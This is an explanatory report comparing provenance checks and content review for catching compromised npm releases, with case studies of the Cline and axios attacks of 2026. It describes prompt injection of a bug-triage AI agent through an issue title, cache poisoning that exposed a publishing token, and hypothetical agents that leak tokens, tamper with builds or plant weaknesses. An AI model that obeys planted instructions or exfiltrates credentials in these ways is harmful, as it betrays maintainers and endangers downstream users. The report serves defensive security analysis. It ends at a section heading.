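# Provenance Anomalies and Content Review as Ways to Catch Compromised Output from AI Agents

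## What provenance checks and content review each look at

Developers assemble most modern software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. npm alone hosts more than 3.57 million packages (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*), and installing the average one means implicitly trusting 79 packages from other people, so one harmful release can spread widely. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, now write a good part of this code, and some hold the credentials to publish it. An attacker may hijack an agent or steal its credentials, or the agent may act against its instructions. Compromised agent output is a harmful change that comes from an agent in any of these ways, or only appears to.

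Content review and provenance checks are two broad ways to catch a harmful change. In content review, a person, a scanner or an AI model examines what the change contains or does. A provenance check examines only where the change came from: who published it, from which source code, and through which build. A provenance anomaly is a departure in any of these from what earlier changes or a stated policy would lead one to expect.

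### One update, two views

Tidy-dates is a small, hypothetical npm package. For two years, every release has come from the project's pipeline, the automated steps that normally test, build and publish its code. Then version 2.4.1 appears. The provenance rows below follow the fields that npm's *Viewing package provenance* lists as available on the registry's website.

| | Version 2.4.0 | Version 2.4.1 |
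|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The project's release workflow | The maintainer's personal account |
| Build environment | GitHub Actions | No record |
| Source commit | Link to a commit in the project's repository | No record |
| Build file | Link to the release workflow's file | No record |
| Public ledger | Link to a log entry | No record |
| Changed files | Date parser, one test | Date parser, package settings, a new file called setup.js |

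A content reviewer works from the last row. The new file downloads and runs a program whenever somebody installs the package. Attackers like install scripts such as this one because npm has traditionally run them automatically with the user's full privileges. But several popular packages need install scripts for legitimate purposes, as GitHub, which runs npm, acknowledged when it announced that npm's next major version would turn them off by default. So the reviewer has to find out what the downloaded program is for.

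A provenance checker flags the release without opening its files, because a personal account published it and every link back to the source is gone. A thief with a stolen password would leave this trace, but so would a maintainer who published an urgent fix from a laptop because the pipeline was down. Each observation is ambiguous, but the innocent explanations are mostly unrelated, so a release that needs both deserves more suspicion than a release that needs one.

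### How a release gets its signature

The provenance rows rely on cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and attestations. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, so people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file. A digital signature ties a hash to a key. The signer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, for example that the package with a given hash came from a particular workflow run on a particular commit.

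Signing used to mean that a maintainer guarded one private key for years, and whoever stole the key could sign as the maintainer until somebody noticed. Sigstore, a free signing system, replaces the long-lived key with one that exists for a single signing. When a release workflow signs a package, the steps run roughly like this:

1. The workflow creates a new pair of keys, private and public, in memory.
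2. It asks the service on which it runs, such as GitHub Actions, for an identity token. This is a short-lived credential that identifies the repository and the workflow, in a standard format called OpenID Connect.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, along with a small piece of data signed with the private key, to prove that it holds that key.
4. Fulcio checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate that binds the public key to the workflow's identity. Fulcio also enters the certificate in a public log.
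5. The workflow signs the attestation, which includes the hash of the package.
6. It submits the signature to Rekor, a second public log, which adds a timestamped entry that nobody can later alter.
7. It throws the private key away and uploads the package to the registry together with the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

Anyone who downloads the package can then recompute its hash, check the signature against the certificate, and confirm from the log that the package was signed while the certificate was valid. These checks still work after the certificate has expired and the private key no longer exists.

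The identity in such a certificate is quite specific. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of release records across five registries, gives the example of undici, a JavaScript library for web requests. Its certificate contains the names of the repository, the workflow file and the branch the workflow ran from.

A verifier learns that a particular workflow signed this file at a particular time and that nobody has altered the file since. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes a valid signature as "a proof of access to that identity while the package was built". The signature doesn't show whether the people behind the repository deserve trust, or whether somebody slipped in bad code before or during the build. The record also doesn't trace the file to a person. *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023), a guide from the Open Source Security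 Foundation (OpenSSF), deliberately excludes authenticating people and judging their intentions, because the workflow produces the package.

Fulcio accepts any valid token as proof of identity, so an attacker who obtains a project's token can get a genuine certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* relies on the public log to expose this, because the unauthorised certificate has to appear there, where the project can find it. But Fulcio does not monitor the log for projects, so the misuse can go unnoticed if the project doesn't check.

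### Publishing without a stored password

The same short-lived identity token can also authenticate releases to a package registry, replacing a stored password or token. This is called trusted publishing. The maintainer registers a repository and a workflow file with the registry once. At release time, the workflow presents its identity token, and the registry checks it against the registration. PyPI then issues an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. npm has offered trusted publishing to everyone since July 2025, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced that npm's publishing tool would automatically attach a provenance attestation to these releases.

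This removes the target attackers most often look for, a long-lived token stored in a build system. On npm, however, ordinary tokens and manual publishing keep working alongside the registered workflow until the maintainer disables them, which npm strongly recommends. This matters for provenance checking because a thief can still publish with a token, but the release will lack the attestation that earlier releases had.

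An attacker who controls the registered workflow can still publish through it, because the registry accepts whatever that workflow sends. npm addresses this with staged publishing, which holds a release until a person approves it with a second authentication factor. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) advises maintainers to let their workflows only stage releases, so that a hijacked workflow cannot publish directly. Staged publishing does not determine what the approver examines, so the defence then depends on content review.

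### How hard the record is to forge

The reliability of a provenance record depends on how hard it is to fake. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard now in version 1.2, ranks this difficulty for builds in three levels.

- Level 1 requires that a record exist. It has to describe what built the package, by what process and from what input. Nobody needs to sign it, and forging it is trivial. Its use is in catching honest mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the main repository.
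- Level 2 requires that a hosted build service, and not somebody's own computer, run the build, and that the service itself generate and sign the record. Tampering with the package after the build now breaks the signature.
- Level 3 requires a hardened build service, which protects the record and the package against tampering while the build is running.

Most of the hardening at level 3 is isolation. A build must not be able to reach the key that signs the provenance, affect another build running at the same time, or plant false entries in a cache, the store of intermediate files that later builds reuse to save time. Every build must also start in a fresh environment, so that earlier builds cannot leave anything behind for it. All of this must hold even between builds of the same project, which is the demanding part. A project's test run and release run may both belong to the same people,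 yet the test run may have executed a stranger's code.

SLSA Level 3 places no requirements on the build steps. It is meant to ensure that a well-intentioned build runs securely, but a project can still have a build that downloads something from the internet and executes it. The record of that build would be accurate and unforgeable, but it would not help catch harmful code in the download. Level 3 also assumes that the build service is honest, and it covers one package at a time, without its dependencies. A separate set of SLSA levels covers how source code is accepted.

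### Valid, expected, consistent

When people say a package "has provenance," they may mean any of three different checks. An attacker may pass one and fail another, so the phrase alone does not show that the package can be trusted.

The weakest provenance check only tests whether a valid signature exists. An attacker can copy the source of tidy-dates into a new repository, add malicious code, set up a release workflow and sign the result through Sigstore. Every signature will verify, because the attacker controls the identity in the certificate.

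A stricter check compares the signature with the package's expected builder and source. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verifying artifacts tells verifiers to compare the build service, the official source repository and the build parameters with expected values, and to reject parameters they do not recognise. The attacker's copy fails this check because it comes from the wrong repository. But the verifier has to know the expected values in advance. With the command described in Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures*, the user must supply the expected signer and the issuer of the signer's identity. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* therefore asks projects to publish their signer's identity somewhere prominent that only trusted people can edit.

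Few users will look up the right signer for hundreds of dependencies, so a third check is attractive because it compares each release with the package's own history. SLSA calls this trust on first use. The verifier accepts the first version and raises an alert when a later one differs. This requires no outside knowledge. Most packages have never had an attestation, and this is the only one of these checks that treats a missing one as a warning sign. In *Securing the software supply chain with the SLSA framework*, Trail of Bits, a security firm that helped design PyPI's attestations, describes the gap this check is meant to fill. A project might normally publish signed level 3 records, and a thief with its upload password might then publish a release with an unsigned level 1 record. That release goes through unless somebody has decided how to treat such a downgrade.

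Comparing a release's provenance with the package's history can flag legitimate changes, such as when a project moves to a new organisation, renames its repository or changes its build service. OpenSSF advised registries to refuse a release whose provenance changes or disappears unexpectedly, but also to give maintainers a way to announce such a change beforehand. The check can't flag anything in a package that has never published provenance, because there is no history to compare against.

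Whichever check is used, someone also has to run it. A registry can do so at upload, which protects every user at once. A user's own tools can do it at installation, or an independent monitor can do it continuously and publish what it finds. If none of them does, the attestation goes unread.

### Ways of judging the content

Content review faces a different difficulty, which Guo and colleagues call the gap between capability and intent. Harmless and malicious packages use the same operating system functions. For example, the JavaScript function that starts another program can launch a build script or open a remote-control channel for an intruder. A reviewer cannot tell from the call alone which use the author intended. The forms of content review differ mainly in what other evidence they use to infer intent.

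Human reading brings the most to content review, because a person can ask why a date library should need the network, but it is slow. To build a reliable test collection, three experts with doctorates in the field each reviewed 7,787 suspected npm packages, and a package counted as malicious only if at least two of them agreed. The work removed 1,367 packages as false positives and took about 287 expert-hours, or a little over two minutes per package. Scanners had already pointed the experts to the suspicious lines, so they did not read whole packages. They were also sorting code that somebody had already reported as malicious, which is easier than spotting the one bad change in a month of ordinary ones.

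Pattern scanners search the text of the code without running it. The simplest match fixed expressions, such as long encoded strings or calls that execute other programs. Better ones trace how data moves, so they can flag code that reads a password file and sends the contents to a server without flagging code that does only one of these. Scanners can detect only what the text expresses. A sandbox runs the package in an isolated environment and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. This shows the package's actual behaviour, but it requires executing untrusted code and captures only what happens during the test.

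The newest group of tools uses AI models. The older machine-learning tools in it learn to tell good packages from bad ones using past examples, which limit what they can recognise. Tools built on large language models use the model to interpret the code, roughly as a human reader would. Some rely on the model's own knowledge, while others first retrieve reports of known malware and then check whether the code's behaviour fits the package's stated purpose. This check tries to assess intent directly.

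Since July 2026 npm has scanned every new release before anyone can install it. The scan typically takes around five minutes, after which the release goes out, waits for manual review or stays blocked. This scan also cannot determine intent from code, so security tools and similar "dual-use" packages can look just like malware. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) therefore requires their maintainers to declare that the package is dual-use and explain its legitimate use in a separate file.

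It also matters whether a review examines source code, as a person reading a proposed change on GitHub does, or the finished package, as a registry's scanner does. The two normally correspond, but an attacker who interferes between them can compromise the package without changing the source.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe how well any of these checks works, including provenance checks. The detection rate is the share of harmful changes the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes it flags. Neither is informative without the other. One scanner in the comparison by Guo and colleagues caught 98.69% of 6,420 malicious packages, but it also flagged 6,234 of 7,288 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of about 86%, so it did only slightly better than a rule that flags everything.

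False alarms do more harm when attacks are rare. In that test collection nearly half the packages were malicious, so about half of the scanner's alerts were correct. If only one release in a thousand were harmful, the same scanner would produce around 855 alerts per thousand releases, and at most one would be correct. For a provenance check, the typical false alarm is the maintainer with the laptop. At that attack rate, even a rule that flags only one honest release in a hundred would raise about ten false alarms for every attack.

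### Three kinds of compromise

How much each method can help depends on how the harmful code reaches users. SLSA's list of threats distinguishes attacks on package publication, on the build process, and on the writing and reviewing of code, among others.

In a compromise outside the pipeline, the attacker uses stolen credentials to publish without going through the project's usual steps. For example, suppose a coding agent works on a maintainer's computer where a publishing token is stored. The agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, follows them, and sends the token to the attacker, who uploads a malicious version by hand.

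When a pipeline is compromised from the inside, harmful code runs within the project's own build or release process, so the records look normal. Suppose a project lets an agent repair failing builds during its release workflow. An error message from a dependency contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by editing the finished files just before the workflow packs and signs them. The altered release then has a genuine signature and a clean source commit.

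A compromised author is a person or agent with legitimate rights who submits a harmful change through the normal route. For example, an agent with permission to propose changes adds a weakness to the login code, perhaps because it followed instructions planted in a bug report or because it is pursuing its own aim. A reviewer approves the change and the usual workflow builds and publishes it, so every entry in the provenance record is true.

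Real attacks often have more than one stage. An intruder may enter through a workflow, steal a token there and then publish from elsewhere. The result of a provenance check depends on the last step, which is how the harmful release reached the registry.

The definitions suggest that provenance should catch compromise outside the pipeline and miss the other two kinds, a hypothesis that can be tested against recent attacks. A thief who bypasses the pipeline cannot easily produce its signature, but the pipeline automatically signs output from a hijacked workflow or a malicious author. Santos-Grueiro makes the same distinction in advance, excluding attackers who control the project's own workflow from the study's threat model because they can publish with the usual evidence.

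The hypothesis could fail in either direction. A stolen token produces no anomaly if the package never had provenance, or if nobody compares the new release with the old ones. The isolation rules of SLSA level 3 are meant to stop some attacks inside the pipeline, so a build service that enforced them might prevent attacks that its signatures could not reveal. Content review doesn't depend on the route an attack takes, so in principle it can catch all three kinds, provided that the harm is visible in what the reviewer examines and that the reviewer can tell it from the many honest changes that look similar.

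## The Cline release of February 2026: a changed publisher gave it away

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent that runs as an extension inside code editors. The project also publishes a command-line version on npm. On 17 February 2026, somebody with a stolen credential published version 2.3.0 of the npm package without using the project's pipeline. The release immediately looked wrong in the registry's public record. But the thief had probably obtained the credential by hijacking a different AI agent three weeks earlier, and no provenance check could have detected that hijacking.

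### From a bug report to a publishing token

In December 2025 Cline's maintainers set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. Whenever anyone opened an issue, a workflow started Anthropic's language model Claude, put the issue's title into Claude's instructions, and let it run commands on the build machine.

This exposed the agent to prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions contained in text it was only meant to work on. Microsoft (2026) observed attempts at this in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. One attempt placed the text in a comment that browsers hide but a model still reads. At Cline, an attacker could put the text in a title. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the security researcher who reported the weakness, describes tests on a copy of the repository in which Claude carried out the planted command every time.

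The agent held no publishing credentials. According to Cline's own account, much of which skybrian's *Postmortem* (2026) reproduces, the agent's workflow could only read the code and write to issues. But it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly builds, the test versions that go out automatically. Anyone who controlled the agent could leave files in the cache for the nightly workflow to load and run, and the nightly workflow held an npm publishing token. Cline published nightly and ordinary versions under one package name, so a token for the first could also publish the second. SLSA's level 3 rule against planting false cache entries addresses the step from the agent to the nightly workflow.

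Khan reported the problem on 1 January, tried three more times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens, which listed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed one. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

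The thief's identity is less certain than most accounts suggest. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue with injected instructions in its title. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened the issue on 28 January and closed it five minutes later. Khan had also seen odd failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, of the kind a tampered cache would produce. So someone very likely used this route. Bargury also attributes the February release to the same account with high confidence, but mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a working log of the investigation, rates that link as low confidence because there is no direct evidence. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

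### Eight hours on the registry

Version 2.3.0 appeared at 11:26 UTC. StepSecurity, a company that monitors package releases, flagged it at 11:40, according to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 19:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 19:30, about eight hours after its release. By then the bad version had been downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

StepSecurity is the only source for the 11:40 alert. It sells this kind of monitoring, and its post is partly an advertisement. In the passage about the product, Likhith writes that the tool "would have flagged this incident", which is odd because, according to the timeline, it did. Still, an alert fourteen minutes after the release is plausible, because the relevant fields were public immediately and a program can compare them in seconds.

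The early alert doesn't seem to have protected many people. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, counted 418,545 downloads of the package over the thirty days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 per eight hours. This average is a rough guide because traffic varies over the day and the total covers every version, but the 4,000 downloads of 2.3.0 look like ordinary demand. Subscribers to the alerts could have acted on them, but everyone else kept installing the newest version until Cline replaced it. Even a one-day cooldown, which delays installing a release until it has been public for a day, would have kept 2.3.0 out.

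### What the registry recorded

Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, printed npm's entries for 2.3.0 and for a nightly build from the same day.

| Registry field | Nightly build | Version 2.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | GitHub Actions | clinebotorg |
| Publisher's email | An automated GitHub address | An address at Cline |
| Trusted-publisher entry | GitHub, with a configuration number | None |
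| Provenance attestation | Link to the attestation | None |
| npm's own signature | Present | Present |

The changes to the publisher, the trusted-publisher entry and the attestation count as one piece of evidence, because publishing with an ordinary token instead of through the registered workflow would by itself explain all three.

Weaker checks would have passed this release. npm signs every package it accepts, and both entries carry a signature from the same npm key, so a tool that only checked for a signature would have found nothing wrong. A check against a list of approved publishers would probably have passed it too, because clinebotorg was Cline's own account. A week earlier, according to a message that Khan reproduces, Cline had audited its npm releases and found that authorised accounts had published all of them and that all matched the source code. Version 2.3.0 would have passed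 the publisher check in that audit but failed the comparison with the source code.

Likhith describes the release as published "manually", but this is an inference. As Santos-Grueiro points out, npm's public records look the same whether a person logs in or a program uses a token. Cline later confirmed that the release was published with a token. At 11:40 the fields showed only that it had not come through the registered workflow.

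### How long the pattern had existed

A changed publisher is suspicious only if earlier releases had a different one, and the sources disagree about whether they did. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing. In its advisory, which Corgea republished as *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), Cline wrote that it had revoked the stolen token and that npm publishing "now uses OIDC provenance via GitHub Actions". This wording suggests that Cline adopted trusted publishing only after the incident, and SafeDep read it that way.

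The nightly build's version number ends in 1771330659, which as Unix time (seconds since the start of 1970) is 12:17 UTC on 17 February, 51 minutes after the malicious release and seven hours before the clean one. Trusted publishing was therefore running well before Cline released its fix, and if the time on StepSecurity's alert is right, it was running before the attack too. The advisory probably means that Cline had by then closed the other route, publishing with tokens. This fits Plate's conclusion from the registry entries that Cline had enabled trusted publishing but had apparently not disabled publishing with tokens.

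But "all" is almost certainly too strong. Khan found that the nightly npm workflow held a publishing token, which trusted publishing makes unnecessary. Cline also audited 41 npm versions from 21 December to 9 February and attributed every one to "authorized Cline org accounts", whereas npm lists GitHub Actions as the publisher of a trusted release. The company may have used that phrase loosely, but the simplest explanation is that Cline switched to trusted publishing between 9 and 17 February, while it was replacing its credentials.

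If so, the pattern that exposed the attack was about a week old at most. If the thief had used the token at the end of January, 2.3.0 would have had the same kind of publisher as the releases around it, and none of them would have had a trusted-publisher entry. A comparison with the package's history would have shown nothing unusual.

Even in February, whether a tool would have flagged 2.3.0 depended on which releases it compared. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one, but Santos-Grueiro notes that the rule ignores test versions, such as nightly builds, when it checks an ordinary release. If Cline had used trusted publishing only for nightly builds by then, pnpm would have accepted 2.3.0. Neither Plate nor Likhith printed the entry for 2.2.3, the release on which the attacker based 2.3.0, so their accounts don't show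 whether this was the case.

### One added command

SafeDep compared 2.3.0 with 2.2.3 and found that only the package's settings file had changed, while the Cline program itself was identical. The file had a new version number and a new install script, whose single command installed the latest version of a program called OpenClaw for the whole machine.

OpenClaw is a legitimate and popular open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, with broad access to its files and terminal. Likhith treats it as a dangerous implant, because it can run permanently in the background and read stored credentials. Plate rates the impact as low and considers the attack closer to a prank, because the release did not set up or start OpenClaw's background service. Plate's assessment fits better, because the command only installs the package. However, the command installed whichever version was newest,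 so what users received depended on OpenClaw's publishers as well as on the attacker.

A reviewer who compared the two versions would have found the new command in seconds but taken longer to decide what it meant. The command contacted no unknown server, stole nothing, and fetched its program from the official registry, so a scanner looking for known malware would have had nothing to match. Cline's developers might even have wanted to bundle another agent with their own.

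Other details count against that explanation. The package did not list OpenClaw as a dependency, which is the normal way to require another package, and Cline's code, which had not changed, did not use it. The version number also moved from 2.2 to 2.3, which by convention indicates new features, but the program had none. A careful reviewer would probably have held the release and asked the maintainers, who could have answered immediately that it was not theirs.

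Automated content checks flagged the release. SafeDep's tool, which uses a language model to evaluate files, flagged the script for installing a global package without the user's consent and without declaring it. Endor Labs' AI-based analysis detected the new script together with the changed publisher and the missing provenance. Neither company gives the time of its first alert, so it is unclear whether content or provenance was the faster signal. They also don't report how often the same tools flag harmless install scripts.

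The attacker also made the content unusually easy to review. A few harmful lines inside Cline's main program, in a package that unpacks to about 54 megabytes, would have been much harder to find than a new command in a short settings file. The registry fields would have been the same in either case.

### The hijacked agent and the stolen token

The anomaly on 17 February revealed the unauthorised release but not the agent's behaviour in January, which is the part closest to compromised agent output. If the agent followed the planted instructions, it did so inside Cline's own workflow, which had started normally, and it published nothing, so there was no new release to compare with the old ones. Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions from the weeks when the agent was exposed. As far as anyone knows this was correct, but a stolen token leaves no mark on the registry until somebody uses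 it.

The earlier compromise left other signs. The injected title was briefly visible on a public page, and the nightly workflow failed in a way that Khan recognised only after weeks of checking Cline's runs. To catch the compromise as it happened, Cline would have had to screen the text the agent read or monitor the commands it ran. Khan advised removing the agent's access to most commands, since an agent that sorts bug reports needs to do little more than read files.

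The anomaly also did not show that the agent was involved, since a token copied from a maintainer's laptop would have produced the same registry entry. Investigators could connect the release to the bug-sorting agent because Khan had already published the weakness and a public archive had kept the deleted issue.

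## The axios releases of March 2026: two versions, one visible anomaly

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, and about 174,000 other npm packages depend on it (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*). On 31 March 2026, six weeks after the Cline release, an attacker published two malicious versions from the lead maintainer's npm account. Version 1.14.1 belonged to the current 1.x line, and 0.30.4 to an older 0.x line that the project still maintained. Both delivered the same malware on the same night, but only 1.14.1 was published in a way that was unusual for its line. This makes the attack unusually useful for comparing provenance with content.

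### A video call and a missing update

The attack began about two weeks earlier, when somebody posing as the founder of a real company contacted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of his later account. The supposed founder invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels that shared LinkedIn posts, and profiles of apparent staff and other open-source maintainers. Saayman then joined a Microsoft Teams meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. During the call, a message told him that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which he assumed was for Teams, but it was a remote access trojan, a program that lets somebody else control the computer.

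*Behind the Scenes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group and that Microsoft independently named the same group. Several other maintainers of popular JavaScript packages had received similar approaches. One of them admits in *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) that a busy day may have prevented the installation.

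### Token or login session

Reports differ on what the attacker took from the computer. Kurmi (2026), in *axios Compromised on npm*, concluded that it must have been a long-lived "classic" npm token. It can't have been a classic token, because npm had permanently revoked them all the previous December (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). It could still have been a newer kind of long-lived token, and Sharma also writes that the attacker stole one.

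The security company Huntress reports that the 1.x release workflow passed npm both a stored token and its trusted-publishing identity, and that npm uses the token when it receives both. Huntress infers that the token actually authenticated every release. The registry entry for 1.14.0 contradicts this, because it records a trusted publisher. But a long-lived token did exist. Saayman said the 0.x line still relied on one, which he then revoked.

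His own words suggest that the attacker more likely used a login session. His post-mortem mentions only stolen "npm account credentials", but Adventures in Nodeland quotes him as saying that the attacker could "hijack from my browser" by "lifting sessions or cookies". The attacker also changed the e-mail address on the npm account, which normally requires being logged in, and used his GitHub account, which an npm token can't unlock. An npm login lasts two hours, and the two malicious releases came 39 minutes apart, so a single session would have been enough for both.

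The attacker most likely hijacked Saayman's sessions and may also have had a token. It is still unknown which of them npm accepted for the two uploads, because its public records look the same in either case. The difference matters for prevention because disabling token publishing would have blocked a stolen token, but not someone using the maintainer's logged-in browser. Saayman had two-factor authentication switched on, but it didn't stop the attack. Feross Aboukhadijeh, the chief executive of the security company Socket, said that such malware takes saved npm tokens and browser sessions together, so neither two-factor authentication nor trusted publishing helps (The Hacker News, 2026). That is a fair point about prevention, but trusted publishing had also given the 1.x line a pattern from which a direct upload would stand out.

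### Each version beside its predecessor

| | 1.14.0, genuine | 1.14.1, malicious | 0.30.3, genuine | 0.30.4, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | GitHub Actions | jasonsaayman | jasonsaayman | jasonsaayman |
| Trusted-publisher entry | Present | None | None | None |
| E-mail address on Saayman's account | Original | Changed | Original | Changed |
| Dependencies | Three | The same three and plain-crypto-js | Three | The same three and plain-crypto-js |

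On the 1.x line, the publisher changed from the project's workflow to a personal account and the trusted-publisher entry disappeared. A program could have detected this as soon as 1.14.1 was public. The 0.x line showed no such change. Santos-Grueiro points out that the maintainers' own 0.30.3 named the same account and also lacked provenance, so 0.30.4 looked like another manual release. A tool can flag 0.30.4 by holding it to the standard of the 1.x line, as pnpm's optional rule does, but it then also flags the legitimate 0.30.3.

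The changed e-mail address is the only difference in these publishing records that appears on both release lines. npm saves the address with every release, so a tool can compare addresses across releases. Santos-Grueiro tested such a check, which caught both malicious versions and raised 17 further alerts in 12 packages across the study's samples. The check's bigger weakness is that the attacker did not need to change the address to publish. An intruder who controls an account can avoid detection by this check by leaving the address alone or restoring it before uploading anything.

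Willison (2026) noticed that the malicious versions had no accompanying releases on GitHub, and considers this a useful warning sign in general. Axios normally published its npm versions and GitHub releases together. The missing releases are also a provenance anomaly, and this one has the advantage of covering 0.30.4, but a checker has to look at GitHub as well as npm to see it. Matching releases would not have been hard to fake, since the attacker controlled a GitHub account with more rights over the project than the maintainer who first responded.

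With those rights, the attacker might have been able to publish the malicious code through the project's own workflow. Version 1.14.1 would then have had ordinary provenance, but the attack would have required a public commit that somebody might have read. The registry entry shows that the malicious release had no provenance, so the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland is wrong to call its provenance valid, as if the attacker had used the workflow.

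### One new dependency

Kurmi compared 1.14.1 with 1.14.0 file by file. Of 86 files, only the settings file, package.json, had changed. It had a new version number and a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, and it no longer had a script that the project's developers use to check their code before committing. The only changes in 0.30.4 were a new version number and the addition of the same dependency.

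So there was no malicious code in axios itself. When npm installed either version, it also fetched plain-crypto-js, whose install script ran a file called setup.js. That file detected the operating system and downloaded a trojan for macOS, Windows or Linux. Somebody who reviewed only the axios package would have had to judge the release from indirect evidence:

- No file in axios imported plain-crypto-js.
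- The changelog had no entry for the new version.
- The version number in package.json did not match the one stored elsewhere in the code.

StepSecurity's scanner picked up all of these, according to Sharma. It is hard to think of a good reason for a release whose only change is a new dependency that nothing uses, although maintainers do forget changelog entries and often leave old dependencies listed after the code stops using them. The unused dependency was just as visible in 0.30.4 as in 1.14.1, because spotting it did not depend on how earlier versions had been released.

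A reviewer who opened the dependency would have had to infer much less. It was a copy of crypto-js, a well-known encryption library, and its 56 library files matched the original exactly. The additions were the install script, setup.js and a spare settings file. The attacker had encoded the server address, shell commands and file names in setup.js so that nobody could read them directly, which an encryption library has no need to do.

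The script setup.js soon removed this evidence from an infected computer. After starting the download, it deleted itself and replaced the package's settings file with the spare one, which listed no install script and gave the version as 4.2.0. Anyone who inspected the folder later would have found a normal-looking library with a version number that did not match the warnings. Content review had to happen before installation, on a copy from the registry, or with a tool that recorded what the script did as it ran.

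### Why a harmless version came first

The attacker published plain-crypto-js 4.2.0 at 05:57 UTC on 30 March. It was a working copy of the real library and had no install script. The malicious version, 4.2.1, followed 18 hours later. Kurmi and Huntress both explain the delay as an attempt to get past scanners that distrust brand-new packages and publishers, since an earlier, clean release gives a package some history.

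Nobody has confirmed the motive, but the explanation fits, and it shows how easily an attacker can influence this kind of signal. A package's age gives a scanner some evidence of its origin but none of its behavior. The decoy could not make setup.js look harmless, and Socket's automated malware scanner flagged version 4.2.1 about six and a half minutes after publication, according to Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026).

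### Who noticed, and by which signal

Most of the times given below come from Saayman's post-mortem, Huntress and Kurmi. Sophos' *axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* and Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic releases detections for the Axios supply chain compromise* (2026) describe those two security companies' own roles.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:59:12 | The attacker publishes plain-crypto-js 4.2.1 |
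| 00:05:41 | Socket's scanner flags it as malware |
| 00:21:58 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| 00:23:27 | Malware runs on a computer that Huntress monitors |
| About 00:45 | Sophos first detects related activity on customers' computers |
| 01:00:57 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4 |
| 01:38 | Another axios maintainer proposes a change to deprecate both versions |
| 01:49 | A Huntress analyst sees the same disguised program at several customers |
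| 01:50 | Elastic files a security advisory with the axios project |
| About 03:15 | npm removes both axios versions |

Content review produced the earliest detection, at 00:05, 16 minutes before the first malicious axios release appeared. At that point, the alert concerned an obscure package that no popular project used. npm began holding new releases for scanning only in July, so version 4.2.1 of the package stayed available. If npm had blocked that version at 00:05, the two axios releases would have had no malware to fetch.

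StepSecurity's scanner rejected axios itself for six reasons, one of which was the missing provenance. Sharma says this happened at the moment of publication but gives no clock time. The earliest timestamp in Kurmi's account is for a test installation at 01:30, when the company was already investigating. None of these accounts describes anyone raising the alarm because of provenance alone, although the anomaly on the 1.x line was public from the start.

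Elastic's detection is the most informative one for the older line. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes a tool, built three days earlier, that monitored the 15,000 most downloaded packages on npm and on PyPI. It compared each new release with the previous one and asked a language model whether the changes were malicious. The alert that Desimone reproduces was for 0.30.4, whose publisher and missing provenance looked normal compared with the previous release. Elastic filed its advisory 49 minutes after that version appeared, so the alert came sooner than that. The tool had raised no false alarms over the weekend, but it was instructed to report only high-confidence cases, and Desimone concedes that the prompt may have been overfitted to the single earlier attack used to develop it.

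Sophos and Huntress instead worked from the behaviour of computers that were already infected. On Windows, the malware copied a system tool and gave the copy the name of another Microsoft program, and a Huntress analyst noticed the copy at unrelated organisations. Elastic had also received alerts about this kind of behaviour before Desimone contacted its security team. The responders knew that a computer was infected but not how it had happened, and they learned the cause from the comparison of the two axios versions.

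Getting the packages removed then took longer than recognising them. StepSecurity posted a warning on the axios project's GitHub page about 20 times, by Sharma's count, and each time the attacker deleted it with Saayman's account. The maintainer who responded first could not remove that account from the project. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that Desimone's e-mail to npm bounced and npm's reporting page returned an error, which led to a public appeal on X for somebody from npm's security team. Huntress' analysts saw what they took to be the first public alarm at 02:56, more than two and a half hours after 1.14.1 appeared.

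### Eighty-nine seconds

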